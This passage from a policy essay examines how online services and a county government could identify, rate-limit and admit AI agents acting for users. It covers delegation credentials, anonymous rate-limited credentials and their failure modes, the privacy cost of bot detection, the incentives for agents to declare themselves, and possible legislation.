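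Delegation credentials are useful only if the agent's provider, the receiving service and the body that verifies the user all support the same format. In November 2026 Cloudflare announced a coalition to take this work to standards bodies, but Rijo reports that the coalition's members are unnamed. ClawBeat's *The next hurdle for AI agents* (2026), an automated summary of a TechCrunch report, lists Meta, Walmart and Stripe among the companies developing an open standard for agents that deal with businesses.

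A government could act sooner on its own services. In *Agents for the few, queues for the many*, Jordan proposes an "Agent Power of Attorney", under which people could let agents from an approved list sign for them at specified services. This would resemble open banking, in which customers can give authorised companies access to their accounts. It would also improve on current practice, in which accountants often log in to tax portals as their clients without any formal delegation. The approved list might become outdated, and people who could afford better agents would then probably use unapproved ones.

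### Counting people instead of agents

The county can count property-tax appeals fairly easily. It knows who owns each house, so it can accept one appeal per house each year, however many agents the owner has.

Other services have no such list, or have good reasons not to ask for names. Suppose the county invites comments on its budget and wants to accept up to three from each resident. Some residents may want to criticise the sheriff or their own employer, and might say nothing if they had to identify themselves.

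A *personhood credential* digitally proves that its holder is a real person without revealing who she is. The issuer gives each person only one. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) propose in *Personhood Credentials* that each site see a different pseudonym for the holder, so sites can't use it to combine their records about her. But the county would still see that the same pseudonym had sent three comments, and could try to work out who wrote them.

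An *anonymous rate-limited credential* avoids this by giving each comment a different tag, calculated as

tag = F(s, c, i)

Here *s* is a secret number that belongs to the resident, *c* is a code for the consultation and *i* is the number of the use, from 1 to 3. The function *F* always gives the same tag for the same three inputs, but tags from different inputs look unrelated. It would work like this:

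1. The issuer checks that the resident is a real person and that it hasn't given her a credential before. Her phone creates *s*, and the issuer certifies the secret without seeing it.
2. The county publishes *c* and the limit of three.
3. For her first comment, the resident's agent calculates a tag with *i* = 1. It sends the tag with a mathematical proof that the tag comes from a certified secret and a number between 1 and 3. The proof reveals neither the secret nor the number.
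4. The county checks the proof, finds that it hasn't seen the tag before and accepts the comment.
5. The second and third comments use *i* = 2 and *i* = 3. Their tags are new, and the county can't tell that all three comments came from one person.
6. A fourth comment has to reuse one of the numbers, which produces a tag the county has already seen. The county refuses the comment. It knows that someone has gone over the limit, but not who.

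If the resident runs ten agents, they all share the same three tags, so she can't get more comments by adding agents. Another consultation would have a different code, so nobody could match its tags to these.

Parts of this already work at scale. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) describes Privacy Pass, a system of anonymous tokens that clients present to sites billions of times a day. Each token works once, but if a client starts to misuse its tokens, a site can't cancel the rest of the batch. Cloudflare is helping to develop more flexible versions, including Anonymous Rate-Limit Credentials, but says that no widely deployed system yet keeps people both anonymous and accountable. A service might also recognise someone from her network address or the time at which she writes, which the tags don't hide.

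### How anonymous limits could fail

An issuer can limit each person to one of its own credentials, but other issuers may give her more. If the county accepts five issuers and a resident has a credential from each, she can send 15 comments instead of three. The issuers could prevent this by comparing records, but they would then have to share information about everyone who had enrolled. A single issuer would be simpler but would have much more power. Cloudflare wants many issuers, which is reasonable for slowing down scrapers but makes it harder to keep a strict count of people.

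People could also lend or sell their credentials. If a campaigner paid 20,000 residents $5 each, he could send 60,000 comments for $100,000. An issuer could require people to keep the secret in a secure chip in their phones and approve each use. This would make selling less convenient, but a resident could still approve three comments she hadn't written in return for $5. A stricter rule that only the resident may use her credential would also block her own agent, and the county couldn't tell her agent from the campaigner's anyway. The limit would still help, because the campaigner would have to find and pay real people instead of just having software write any number of comments for very little.

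Some people would struggle to get a credential. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity. Others have documents but no suitable phone. An issuer could scan people's irises instead, but many would reasonably object. A public office should therefore keep another way to take part, such as a staffed desk, even if it is slower.

The issuer could also abuse its position. It could exclude someone from every service that required a credential by refusing to issue one or revoking it. It could also secretly create 10,000 credentials for itself and send 30,000 comments, and the system's anonymity would help hide the fraud. Auditors could look for this by comparing the number of credentials issued with the number of people enrolled. Cloudflare adds that once sites can demand proof of one fact, they may demand others, such as proof that a visitor owns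 an approved device. That would exclude people with older phones.

### The privacy cost of blocking agents

Blocking all agents instead of asking them to identify themselves can still intrude on people's privacy, because a service usually has to examine every visitor to find the agents. Wang and colleagues' classifier used 418 features of each visitor's browser and 50 of the visitor's behaviour. A shop that collected the same data would learn a lot about its human customers and could use the data to track them.

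How much privacy a user loses when her agent identifies itself depends on what the service asks for. A signed request reveals the agent's provider but not the user. A delegation credential reveals who the user is. The homeowner loses little privacy by using one to appeal to the county, which already knows she owns the house. She loses much more if 40 shops learn her name because her agent checked the price of a kettle.

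A service should therefore ask only for what the task requires. An agent needs only a signature to view a product page, but it needs an account or a means of payment to place an order, and proof of the owner's authorisation to file a tax appeal. An anonymous credential is enough to comment on the budget. Cloudflare expects that without options like these, some sites will require an account before anyone can see their content, which would reduce privacy even for people who never use an agent.

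### Why would an agent declare itself?

An agent has little reason to identify itself if the site will then block it. Suppose a completed task is worth *V* to the agent's provider. Let *q* be the chance that the site admits a declared agent, *d* the chance that it catches and blocks an undeclared one, and *P* the penalty the provider pays when that happens. Declaring is at least as profitable as hiding when

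qV ≥ (1 − d)V − dP

Suppose a task is worth $1 and an undeclared agent has a 30% chance of being detected. If the site blocks every declared agent, the penalty would have to be at least $2.33 to make hiding unprofitable. If the site admits 80% of declared agents, declaring is more profitable even without a penalty, because it earns 80 cents on average and hiding earns 70.

The calculation leaves out reputation and any wish to behave honestly, but it helps explain the dispute over Comet, which Amazon's terms would have barred even if it had been honestly labelled.

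A presenter at an IETF meeting argued that the incentives of users and sites are aligned, because users want to automate tasks and sites want users. That is probably true of a shop that only wants to sell its products, but less true of a shop with its own assistant or a site that earns its money from advertising. ClawBeat reports that anti-bot checks have accidentally stopped agents even at Walmart, which is a partner of the companies that make the agents.

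Current tools give some advantage to agents that identify themselves honestly. Akamai's *Bot Management for the Agentic Era* warns that well-meaning agents that don't authenticate themselves may end up in the same category as harmful bots. According to *The age of agents*, Cloudflare has a separate category for agents that act for users, sign their requests and follow its policy. But site owners can still challenge, delay or block an agent whose signature is valid, according to Akamai's *Redefine Trust with Web Bot Authentication*.

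A site that wants agents to identify themselves could give those that do higher limits, as Wikimedia does for automated traffic, and spare them CAPTCHAs. It could also tell a blocked agent which rule it broke, so its provider can fix the problem.

### What the law could add

Some sites would still prefer to block every agent, so voluntary benefits may not be enough. A law could forbid providers from disguising their agents when a service requests identification, with a penalty large enough to make hiding unprofitable. It could also forbid large services from refusing an identified agent only because it is an agent. Certified delegation is one way to define this second duty.

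The case for requiring organizations to admit agents is strongest for public offices, since people can't go elsewhere. Jordan also warns that if agents can't use public services openly, companies will find ways for them to pose as the applicants. The county would then be dealing with the same agents but know less about them.

Existing US law is an uncertain substitute. Srinivasan argued in January 2026 that hacking laws protect sites well if the sites have technical barriers, and a signature check could serve as one. But after the Ninth Circuit's August ruling, those laws may not apply to a provider that hides an agent in the user's browser.

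The same legislation should restrict what services do with the information they receive. A shop that identifies an agent in order to apply a limit shouldn't be free to sell a record of the homeowner's errands. Issuers of personhood credentials should have to give reasons when they refuse someone and allow an appeal.

A legislature would need to pass the duty for agents to identify themselves together with a duty for shops to admit them. If it passed only the duty to identify, shops could use it to block every agent whose provider obeyed the law.
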